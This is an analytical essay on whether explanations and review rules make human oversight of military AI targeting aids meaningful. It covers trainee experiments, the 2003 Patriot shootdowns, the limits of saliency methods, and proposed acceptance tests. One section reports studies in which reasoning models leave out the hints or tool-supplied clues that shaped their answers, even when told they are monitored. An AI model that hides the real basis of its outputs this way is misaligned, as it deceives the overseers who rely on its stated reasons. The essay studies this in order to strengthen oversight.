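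Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter account of the same experiments by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, points out that the briefing had warned trainees about incorrect labels. It also suggests that people prefer their own eyes to an unfamiliar technology. But the trainees may have been right to ignore the labels, which would make this appropriate reliance rather than algorithm aversion. Half of the labels they saw were wrong, and a label that is right half the time doesn't help them choose between shooting and holding fire.

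The trainees needed help with the camera, which had an unusual shape. The researchers used a model to estimate how often trainees decided correctly when a person in military clothing had an incorrect label. In clear footage, the estimates were 94 per cent when the person held a rifle and 32 per cent when the person held the camera. In blurred footage, they were 87 and 20 per cent. Most trainees who saw the mislabelled person with the camera therefore shot someone who posed no threat.

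Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless think that the trainees were hesitant to shoot. They report that in clear footage trainees were right 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9 per cent of the time when they should have fired. About half of the clips called for each response, so these figures imply an overall accuracy of about 82 per cent, but it was 77.6. The figures do fit if they mean that 96.1 per cent of the trainees' decisions to hold fire and 68.9 per cent of their decisions to shoot were correct. In that case, 31 per cent of the shots hit someone holding a camera or a phone. The trainees would then have been too quick to shoot, and a reliable label reading "camera" could have prevented some of those shots if the trainees had believed it.

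A label also conveys much less than an explanation display, and the trainees were under little pressure. Several found the clips too slow, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note that this may have made the labels less useful than they would be in combat.

### The Patriot crews of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and later a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. They write that an established practice of defaulting to automated settings made the cascade more likely.

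British investigators concluded, in findings the Ministry of Defence summarised in 2004, that the Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too general, that the Tornado's friendly identification signal had probably failed, and that the Patriot crew's training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the US army had trained operators to trust the system's software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but not this war, in which the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

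The crews did roughly what their training had prepared them to do, so it would be unfair to blame only their automation bias. Kahn and colleagues distinguish an individual's bias from procedures that tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Their experiment could detect only individual bias. They suspect that procedures also explain Israel's use of Lavender. They think early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that commanders had decided what level of confidence to accept. Whether or not they are right about Lavender, an army's training and procedures can create overtrust in officers who would show none in a survey.

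An explanation display might not have saved the Tornado. If the screen had listed the features of its flight that matched the criteria for a missile, the operators would have seen true reasons for treating it as one. A warning that friendly aircraft could meet the same criteria would have been more useful.

Kahn and colleagues contrast overtrust with the case of the USS Vincennes. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Distrust of the machine made people more likely to fire in that case, as it did with the trainees who ignored correct labels on a camera, because distrust holds back force only when the machine recommends it.

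### Better judgement or a weaker brake

Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have repeated their fear of automation bias so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom, though they have little evidence from war and pay little attention to research on algorithm aversion. Dorsey and Bo worry that targeting aids already constrain human decisions in practice. Both views could be right, because the surveys and the field reports cover different conditions.

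Aversion to AI advice in an experiment may also fade with use. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. About half of the AI advice at West Point and half of the labels in Australia were wrong, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than people using an aid that is usually right.

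Targeting aids usually recommend strikes, so in the Israeli experiments distrusting the aid meant approving fewer strikes. Source data reduced this distrust, a result that can be interpreted in two ways.

The hopeful interpretation is that participants had refused some strikes merely because a machine proposed them, and that the data gave them a better basis for judgment. Equally good evidence should count equally, whether a person or a machine collected it. Refusing a strike can also lead to deaths if the spared launcher later fires. Hood (2023), in a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, offers some support. Experienced professionals were more accurate at cognitive tasks when they worked with AI agents whose recommendations were more explainable, although people who considered themselves experts were reluctant to engage with the more sophisticated algorithms. This gain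 in accuracy is better evidence for explanations than a rise in approvals. But Hood's agents recommended settings for a user interface, which a person can try out and reverse, unlike a strike.

The worrying interpretation is that the display weakened a justified reluctance to strike. The aversion was strongest for strikes with high expected collateral damage, which are the ones people should hesitate over most. Greater certainty about the target can properly affect the decision, because it makes the military advantage more certain, but it doesn't make nearby civilians any safer. If participants had refused because too many people would die, three points of source data should not have changed their minds.

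An experiment could distinguish between these interpretations if it assigned source data at random, included some wrong recommendations and varied the number of expected civilian deaths. The table lists the results expected under each interpretation.

| Recommendation | If source data improves judgement | If source data removes a brake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound target, little expected harm | Approvals rise | Approvals rise |
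| Wrong target, with the error visible in the source data | Approvals fall | Approvals rise or stay the same |
| Sound target, clearly excessive expected harm | Approvals stay low | Approvals rise |
| Sound target, with expected deaths raised from 2 to 20 | Approvals drop as sharply as without the data | Approvals drop less sharply |

The first row cannot distinguish between them, so an experiment with only sound recommendations and little expected harm would look like a success either way. The third row matters most for the law on proportionality and is the hardest to design, because commanders and lawyers would have to agree beforehand that the harm was excessive. The researchers would also need to repeat the test after participants had used the aid for some weeks, to see whether any aversion remained for a display to reduce.

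On present evidence, the worrying interpretation deserves more weight for strikes with high expected harm. Participants' willingness to approve changed, but nothing in the result indicates that they caught more errors. For strikes with little expected harm, the case for reducing aversion is stronger, because rejecting sound intelligence does little to protect civilians.

Even if distrust is a useful restraint, it is a weak one at the scale of these systems. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and that armed forces have often held back partly because they couldn't find or strike every target. Shereshevsky compares a traditional process that identifies 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. He describes the danger to restraint as a theoretical argument, not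 an empirical finding. If distrust led reviewers to refuse 10% of the AI system's targets, 16,425 would remain. They would have to refuse more than 99% to get back to 100.

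## Whether the displayed reasons are the system's actual reasons

Experiments on reviewers mostly measure how people respond to an explanation, not whether it is true. A displayed explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the system's output. One that satisfies its reader is called plausible, but it may not be faithful, and no one can tell whether it is just by reading it.

Suppose developers train a targeting model on images of missile launchers, most of them taken at one depot with a wire fence. The model learns to associate the fence with the label "launcher". Later, a fuel truck parks beside a similar fence, and the model labels it a launcher with a score of 87 per cent. The display highlights the truck, so the reviewer sees nothing odd, although most of the score came from the fence.

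### How software decides what to highlight

A heat map is a form of feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the output. The simplest method calculates how much the launcher score would change if each pixel changed slightly, then colours the most sensitive pixels. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, does this on a coarser internal map in one of the network's last layers, so it highlights regions instead of single pixels. Because both methods measure the effect of small changes, they can miss a region that matters when the score is already close to its maximum and small changes barely move it.

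LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), hides parts of the image instead:

1. The software divides the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. It makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. The model scores every copy.
4. The software fits a simple formula that predicts the score by adding up a weight for each visible patch. Copies closest to the original count most.
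5. The display highlights the patches with the largest weights.

The reviewer therefore sees an explanation of the simple formula, which may be a poor copy of the model. If the model responds only when a truck and a fence appear together, no sum of separate weights will reproduce its scores exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues also noted that patches cannot explain a model that labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, since the tone is in every patch. Haze across a drone image could cause the same problem.

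Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, which averages each region's contribution over every order in which the regions could appear. For the fuel truck, suppose the score is 7 per cent with both regions hidden, 27 with only the truck visible, 57 with only the fence visible and 87 with both visible.

| Order of appearance | Points added by the truck | Points added by the fence |
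| --- | --- | --- |
| Truck, then fence | 20 | 60 |
| Fence, then truck | 30 | 50 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 25 | 55 |

Here SHAP would expose the error. In practice, however, most models cannot process an image with a region missing, so the software has to fill the gap. Common approximations assume that regions vary independently, but launchers and fences appeared together in the training images. The filled-in images may therefore be unlike any the model was trained on, and its scores on them may not show how it handled the real image. The result also depends on which regions the software scores. If it scores only patches inside the box around the vehicle, the fence can't receive any credit.

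### Heat maps that barely depend on the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on what a model has learned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. Simple gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM maps barely did, even when the network had lost everything it had learned. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without using a trained model.

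*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the result depends on the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backprop highlighted that object and passed the test. A method that fails on one kind of image may therefore work on another, which is a reason to test a display on the images its reviewers will see.

More recent work suggests that the problem goes beyond those two methods. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs. In one version of the training data, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a translucent watermark. In a second, half of each had it, so it didn't help distinguish them, and a third version had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first version did learn to use the watermark, since their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 (0.5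 is guessing and 1 is perfect) when it stopped predicting the animal.

The heat maps did not reflect this difference. All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in test images, even for networks that had never seen one in training. The presence of a watermark explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in the importance the maps gave that area, while what the network had learned about watermarks explained at most 3 per cent. The maps mainly followed whatever stood out, which in an overhead image of open ground is often the vehicle. Clark and colleagues did not test LIME or Grad-CAM, but Grad-CAM has a different weakness, which is that it cannot highlight something missing from the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a coloured patch that the researchers had added to the training images. It then mistook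 sheep without the patch for cows, and Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep.

Heat maps have exposed shortcuts in image classifiers, including one that identified wolves by the snow behind them. But *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports that this depends on knowing what to look for. The researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, to judge whether a classifier was fit for use. None of the explanation methods helped participants who had not been warned about possible shortcuts. People reviewing targets face the same difficulty when they don't know which shortcut a system might be using.

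### The truck and the fence

Radar images provide evidence that vehicle classifiers can learn from the background. Networks score about 99 per cent on MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the vehicle and most of the ground around it, then trained a network on the narrow frame that remained. The network was still right 73.3 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. On a newer set with 40 types of civilian vehicle, a network that never saw the vehicles scored 63.3 per cent, against 2.5 per cent for guessing.

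Those networks had only the background to learn from, so the figures show that a shortcut was available, not that an ordinary network would use it. A test on unfamiliar scenes is better evidence. A network trained and tested on full images was right 22.8 per cent of the time, compared with 30.8 per cent for one given only the vehicles, so the extra information in the full images had made the network worse. A model pretrained specifically on radar images did not solve the problem either.

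If the heat map highlights the fuel truck, a reviewer would probably conclude that the model had recognised the vehicle's shape. The cylindrical tank looks a little like a launch tube, which seems to confirm the launcher label, so the reviewer approves the strike. A reviewer who knows launchers well might look at the truck and reject the label despite the heat map.

Covering parts of the image would reveal the error. The score falls only to 57 per cent with the truck hidden, but to 27 per cent with the fence hidden. If the model recognised launchers, these results should be roughly reversed. The blank area can also affect the score, so testers need to check for that. Shaya checked by giving a network only the position of the blank area. It scored 5.2 per cent, far too little to explain the 63.3 per cent.

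The reviewer could also ask for another image, but a second pass over the same spot would show the same fence. The software might return the same wrong label with an equally high score, which would look like confirmation. An image taken after the truck has moved away from the fence, or footage of it refuelling other vehicles, would be much more useful.

Attribution can also reveal this kind of error if testers apply it to whole sets of images. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) used Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, to measure how much radar classifiers relied on the ground around military vehicles. They already suspected that the background was influencing the classifiers, and they treated it as a separate region.

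### Rationales written by language models

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, lists six US defence initiatives from November 2024 to July 2025 that explicitly use language models for planning or decision support. A language model writes a rationale the same way it writes any other text, by predicting one piece after another. This process does not guarantee that the rationale describes how the system reached its recommendation. If separate vision software labelled the truck, the language model may have received only the label and the score. In that case, a sentence such as "the vehicle has the length of a known launcher" would give a reason that fits the label without reporting why the vision software chose it.

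Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can shape the answer, because each new piece of text depends on what came before. But factors that don't appear in the text can also shape the answer.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether models disclose their actual reasons. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that an expert favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, its chain of thought should have mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

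Young then ran a similar test on 12 models with downloadable weights. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of the cases where it had changed their answer. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 per cent, nearly double the earlier figure, possibly because Young's hints were more explicit and the criteria for acknowledgement were broader. The rate depends on the model and the test, so an army can't assume that either the low or the high figure applies to its own system.

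Openness also varied with the type of hint and was lowest (35.5 per cent) when the hint was that the model had given the same answer before. An old database entry that calls a building a command post might influence a targeting aid in a similar way. About 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought referred to the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did, according to a rough keyword count. A display that shows only the final answer would therefore omit most of these references.

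*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest match to a targeting aid that reads intelligence files. The researchers gave 15 models clues about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned. Some clues were plain summaries, and others were raw emails or notes from which the model had to infer the preference. All 15 models were less likely to acknowledge tailoring their answer when the clue came through the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. All 15 were also less likely to acknowledge it when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. A targeting aid might read staff emails showing that the commander already believes a school is a command post, and produce an assessment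 that agrees without mentioning the emails.

Images create similar problems. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on about 5,300 pairs of images, each an original and a copy with one object removed. The models' explanations sometimes omitted objects whose removal had greatly changed the answer probabilities and mentioned objects whose removal had barely changed them. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found that models rarely mention subtle biases in images, such as a fence in the background, even when trained to reason.

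Readers may be unable to identify the decisive step in a rationale even when the rationale contains it. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small models 50 times from each step of their reasoning to see how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two sentences raised the possibility of a mistake, but only the second affected the chance of reaching that answer, increasing it from about 52 to 94 per cent. Other language models were only partly able to pick out the important steps from the text.

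Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think that hint tests make rationales look worse than they are. Any short account of a huge calculation must leave things out, so a rationale that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. When they sampled one model's reasoning 16 times after a hint from a supposed professor, the chance that at least one sample mentioned the hint was close to 90 per cent. Extra samples hardly raised that chance for hints hidden in formatting or data tags. They also found that a chain of thought can carry a hint's influence without naming the hint.

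This criticism of the tests is fair, but it helps little for a reviewer, who normally sees one rationale rather than 16. If the rationale for the fuel truck accurately describes the tank's contribution but leaves out the fence, it omits the one factor that matters.

### What a list of sources claims

A list of source data can't misrepresent the model's reasoning if it makes no claim about that reasoning. Whether a drone image from 14:10 shows a truck beside a fence doesn't depend on how the model used the image. The reviewer can open the image, check the time and compare it with data from another sensor.

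Heading a list of sources "Reasons for this recommendation" rather than "Available evidence" implies that those sources affected the software's result. A log can show which files the model received, but not which of them affected the result. The model might have received ten reports and based its answer almost entirely on one. A list of accurate entries can also mislead if the software that recommended the target selects only the sources that support its recommendation.

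### Does an unfaithful display still help?

One answer is that faithfulness matters little for approving a target, because the reviewer must verify the target, not the model's reasoning. If a rationale mentions a launch tube, the reviewer can look for one and find a fuel tank instead. The claim is useful because the reviewer can check it, even if it had nothing to do with the model's output. The experiments with law-school questions offer some support. People corrected somewhat more of the AI's mistakes when they saw explanations by human experts, which were not a record of the AI's reasoning, though the difference may be due to chance.

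The opposing answer is that a reason chosen to fit the recommendation is weak evidence, even when it is true. Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong, and the software can find an accurate supporting fact for 95 per cent of the right recommendations and 80 per cent of the wrong ones. Confirming such a fact reduces the chance of error only from 10 to 8.6 per cent. If a second drone pass supports 95 per cent of the right recommendations but only 5 per cent of the wrong ones, its support reduces the chance of error from 10 to 0.6 per cent.

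An unfaithful display can also do harm after the decision. If the model is responding to a fence but the reviewer believes it recognises vehicles by their shape, the reviewer will trust it the next time a fence appears. If the strike goes wrong, investigators who rely on the display will look for a fault in how the model recognises shapes and may leave the real fault in place.

The first answer is right about verifying a particular target, provided the reviewer has the time and access to look beyond what the software selected. It doesn't support the larger claim that the reviewer understands the system's output, which Britain's principles for military AI require. To support that claim, someone has to test whether the explanation reflects the software's actual reasons, for example by covering the truck and seeing whether the software still reports a launcher.

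## Designs and rules meant to make review more than approval

Even a faithful display is of little use if reviewers accept its reasons without testing them. Designers can try to prevent this by changing what reviewers see and when, and commanders can set rules for how reviewers work.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick reaction and makes someone think a decision through. Doctors use checklists and pauses before a final diagnosis for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the idea on 199 online volunteers, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal and replace it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly three times in four. In one version, people answered first and could revise after seeing the AI's suggestion and explanation. In a second,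 they had to click a button to see the suggestion, and in a third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

| | Explanation shown at once | Forcing functions | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI's wrong identification | 64% | 48% | n/a |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing functions raised the rate at which people caught the AI's errors from 36 to 52 per cent, but people working without AI still did much better on those questions. Results across all questions hardly changed, which implies that people did slightly worse when the AI was right. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly.

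Users found the forcing functions significantly more complex than explanations shown immediately. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do better with the designs they liked and trusted less.

More recent studies suggest that people hold on to a judgement once they have made it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who had already assessed a sample were reluctant to accept contradictory AI advice, whether or not it was right. The study put the frequency of automation bias at about 7 per cent. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but seemed to make it more severe. When Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve visual puzzles before seeing the AI's answer, those who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81.8 per cent of the time when they were least confident and 35.9 per cent when they were most confident. Answering first therefore helps confident reviewers resist bad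 advice, but it also makes them less likely to accept advice that would correct a mistake.

An analyst using a targeting aid could label a vehicle in a drone image before seeing the software's label. But the analyst would still know that the software had nominated the vehicle, because only nominated vehicles enter the queue. To hide the recommendation fully, designers would have to mix in vehicles that the software had not nominated. If these made up a quarter of the images, the queue would grow by a third.

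### Evidence without a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a more radical change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). His "evaluative AI" helps users rule out unlikely options, then shows them evidence for and against any hypothesis they choose to examine. It need not recommend anything. A reviewer could open "launcher" and see that the tube is the right length but no support vehicles are nearby, then open "fuel truck" and see a hose at the back.

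Tests of this idea have had mixed results. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that it made people more accurate and less reliant on the AI than a recommendation did, though they also rejected good advice slightly more often. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no significant improvement when people estimated whether strangers earned more than the median income. Le's participants judged house prices from six features and saw some evidence automatically. Kornowicz's participants had 20 facts to consider about each stranger and had to click to see the evidence, which they engaged with only superficially. Busy reviewers may not read evidence they have to ask for.

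Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a less obvious effect. They asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, with help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. People who saw only evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly, but the amount of evidence people needed before saying yes did. Benk and Miller measured this with the criterion from signal detection theory:

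c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of real themes that a person accepts, F is the share of false themes they accept, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A lower c means the person demands less evidence. Compared with having no AI, a recommendation lowered c by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence alone made no significant difference.

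Suppose a reviewer approves 69 per cent of real launchers and 7 per cent of fuel trucks. If c falls by 0.34 and the reviewer gets no better at telling the two apart, these rates rise to 80 and 12 per cent. With equal numbers of launchers and fuel trucks, accuracy would rise slightly, but the reviewer would approve nearly twice as many attacks on fuel trucks. Knowledge of the task did not prevent this shift in Benk and Miller's participants, though none of them was a professional analyst.

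The result supports showing evidence without a recommendation when wrongly approving a target is much worse than missing one. The extra 20 seconds per decision would add about five and a half hours of work per 1,000 decisions, and real intelligence would probably take longer to weigh than a word puzzle.

### Showing doubt and missing information

A display could also show what information is missing, for instance that nobody has photographed a building since 07:05 or checked its basement. A warning of uncertainty alone may not be enough. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who saw the AI's confidence whenever it was low did no better than people who saw only the explanation.

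*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface closer to a list of gaps, which set out a task's requirements and the assumptions made by an AI agent operating a computer. People who used it to check the agent's work found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. In targeting, extra confidence without extra accuracy could make things worse.

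Drawing attention to a particular change looks more promising. In *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), 25 military students supervised a simulated intelligence task while software tracked their eyes and highlighted critical changes they had missed. Their performance improved significantly. Such a tool might alert a commander to children arriving at a school by bus after a strike has been approved, but only if a sensor still covers the school and the software classifies the bus's arrival as a critical change.

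Rejecting a recommendation should also be as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If approval takes one click and rejection requires a form, the interface favours approval whatever reasons it displays. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reviewers to give a written reason whether they agree or disagree, and auditing a sample of approvals for rubber-stamping. Auditors would need operational logs of the kind proposed in Geneva.

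### Rules for reviewers

Suppose a headquarters reviews 1,000 recommendations a day and spends five minutes on each. That takes 83 hours, or 11 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. The table shows roughly what different rules would add to that workload.

| Rule | Extra time per day |
| --- | --- |
| Plant false targets as 3 per cent of the queue | 2.5 hours |
| Require a one-minute written reason for every decision | 17 hours |
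| Cap each reviewer at 60 targets per shift | 50 hours |
| Have a second person review every target separately | 83 hours |
| Raise the minimum review time to 15 minutes | 167 hours |
| Fly a new 20-minute drone pass over every target | 333 flight hours |

*Planted false targets* are cheap and have long been used in airport security. Screening software inserts images of bombs, guns and knives into X-rays of passengers' bags, records whether the screener notices, and then reveals the test. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million such tests at a European airport. Screeners who found more planted images were also more likely to catch people carrying real prohibited items in covert tests. However, they found only 79 per cent of the real items, a smaller share than of the planted images, probably because some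 planted images were unrealistically easy.

An army could plant fuel trucks mislabelled as launchers in the review queue and count how many its reviewers reject. Planting them also counters people's tendency to miss things they rarely see. An approved fake might reach a weapon, so the software would have to block fakes reliably, or the army would have to run the tests on a copy of the queue.

*Minimum times and caps* give reviewers time to check but don't ensure that they do. The 30-second wait in Buçinca's experiment is modest evidence for a minimum, since it reduced reliance on wrong advice about as well as the other forcing functions. A cap is harder to evade than a timer, because a reviewer who rushes through 60 targets gains nothing by finishing early. Airport screening is a partial precedent, since the screeners in Buser's study usually changed position after about 20 minutes.

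Requiring *a second source* has the strongest rationale, but that source must be independent of the first. A language model's summary of the original evidence does not qualify, because it adds no new evidence.

*Two-person approval* also depends on the reviewers making independent mistakes. Suppose each reviewer catches 60 of 100 wrong recommendations. If the ones they miss are unrelated, 16 get past both. But if 30 can't be detected from the screen they share, and each reviewer catches 60 of the other 70, about 31 get past both. The second reviewer should therefore work without seeing the first one's answer, and preferably with different data.

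*Training on known failures* should include practice with wrong advice. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations in which the AI is deliberately wrong. It also recommends that doctors make their own assessment first and pause when the AI contradicts what they see. Kahn and colleagues think military education can reduce automation bias. But Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which intervening at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching people about bias beforehand, so training is a poor substitute for changing the review itself.

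### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union has turned some of these ideas into law for civilian systems. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Overseers must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. This requirement is weak because someone can be aware of the bias and still approve every recommendation.

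The rule on remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, is much more specific. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. A targeting aid that nominates people from records or images creates a similar risk of mistaken identity, with worse consequences. But EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where officials might most want to use biometric identification.

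The EU AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as the European Commission explains. For civilian providers, most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems have been delayed until 2 December 2027, according to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Article 14 also leaves open how to prove that oversight works. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare checklists with experiments. With a checklist, an auditor can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have attended a course, but not that staff catch errors. An experiment can show whether they do, but it takes time and expertise and must be repeated whenever the system or its users change. Langer and colleagues warn that without testable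 standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. An army that copied Article 14 would have the same problem.

### An acceptance test for a targeting aid

An army could run such an experiment before it accepts a targeting aid. It would first have to decide how many planted errors it needs. If reviewers catch a share p of n errors, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

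For a true error-catching rate of 80 per cent, this gives:

| Planted errors | Margin of error |
| --- | --- |
| 25 | ±16 percentage points |
| 100 | ±8 |
| 400 | ±4 |
| 1,600 | ±2 |

With 25 errors, the army could hardly distinguish reviewers who miss one error in three from reviewers who miss one in 20. Four hundred errors is a reasonable compromise, but the number of recommendations needed to include that many depends on how common errors are.

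| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Recommendations needed for 400 errors | Time at five minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 20,000 | 1,667 hours |
| 10% | 4,000 | 333 hours |
| 30% | 1,333 | 111 hours |

A share of 2 per cent might be realistic but is very expensive to test. At 30 per cent, reviewers would soon learn to distrust the aid. The mammogram experiment in which even very experienced radiologists followed bad advice used this share, with 12 wrong suggestions in 40. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the researchers first showed ten correct suggestions to make the system credible. A targeting test could borrow that opening and use a share of 10 per cent:

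| Element | Specification |
| --- | --- |
| Reviewers | 40 officers of the kind who will use the aid |
| Sample | 100 recommendations per officer with the display and 100 different ones without it, half of the officers starting with each |
| Planted errors | 10 in each 100, after an opening run of 20 sound recommendations |
| Kinds of error | Wrong labels, outdated records, and civilians whom the display omits |
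| Workload | The fastest pace planned for war (here five minutes each), in full shifts with a visible queue |
| Measures | Share of planted errors rejected, and share of sound recommendations rejected |
| Pass mark | With the display, at least 340 of 400 errors rejected and no more than 10 per cent of sound recommendations rejected; no fewer errors rejected than without it |

The second measure prevents officers from passing by rejecting everything. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, uses the same two measures under the names "corrective override" and "detrimental override". Comparing results with and without the display shows whether the reasons help or the officers would have caught the errors anyway.

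The pass mark of 340 out of 400 errors caught, or 85 per cent, allows for one careless officer who may miss several. If differences between officers account for a tenth of the variation in results, the 400 errors provide only about as much information as 210 independent ones, and the margin of error is about five percentage points. A result of 85 per cent then gives reasonable confidence that the true detection rate is at least 80 per cent.

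No statistical rule shows that 80 per cent is good enough. If an aid produces 1,000 recommendations a day and 5 per cent are wrong, reviewers who catch 85 per cent of the errors still approve seven or eight wrong targets every day. An army should therefore set the pass mark together with limits on the aid's error rate and on the number of targets.

The test is also likely to overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because errors are probably rarer in real use. Planting false targets after the aid enters service would help correct for this, though judging individuals would take time. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, it took an average of 214 planted images to score one screener reliably enough to make decisions about them. A targeting officer who reviews 96 recommendations per shift, 3 per cent of them planted, would need about 74 shifts to see that many.

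### Published standards and military objections

The published American, British, NATO and Israeli policies contain no clear equivalent to this test, though an army may apply a secret numerical standard.

Speed is the most obvious reason for a military to resist these proposals. A 15-minute minimum would give up much of the time that targeting aids save, and a mobile launcher could fire and leave before the time was up. That risk is a good reason to exempt urgent threats, but a weak reason to hurry a strike on a fixed target such as a building. The military would have to audit its exemptions, because officers under pressure might otherwise classify everything as urgent.

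An enemy can also exploit review rules. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that attackers may target human oversight itself. An enemy who knew that each reviewer was allowed only 60 targets a day might put out hundreds of decoys to use up that quota. An army could respond by keeping the exact cap secret and calling in more reviewers, which wouldn't shorten the reviews.

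These objections don't apply to the acceptance test, which would take each of the 40 officers about 17 hours before the aid enters service. The test also doesn't set a pace, so an army that believes its officers can review a target properly in 72 seconds could run it at that pace and publish the result.
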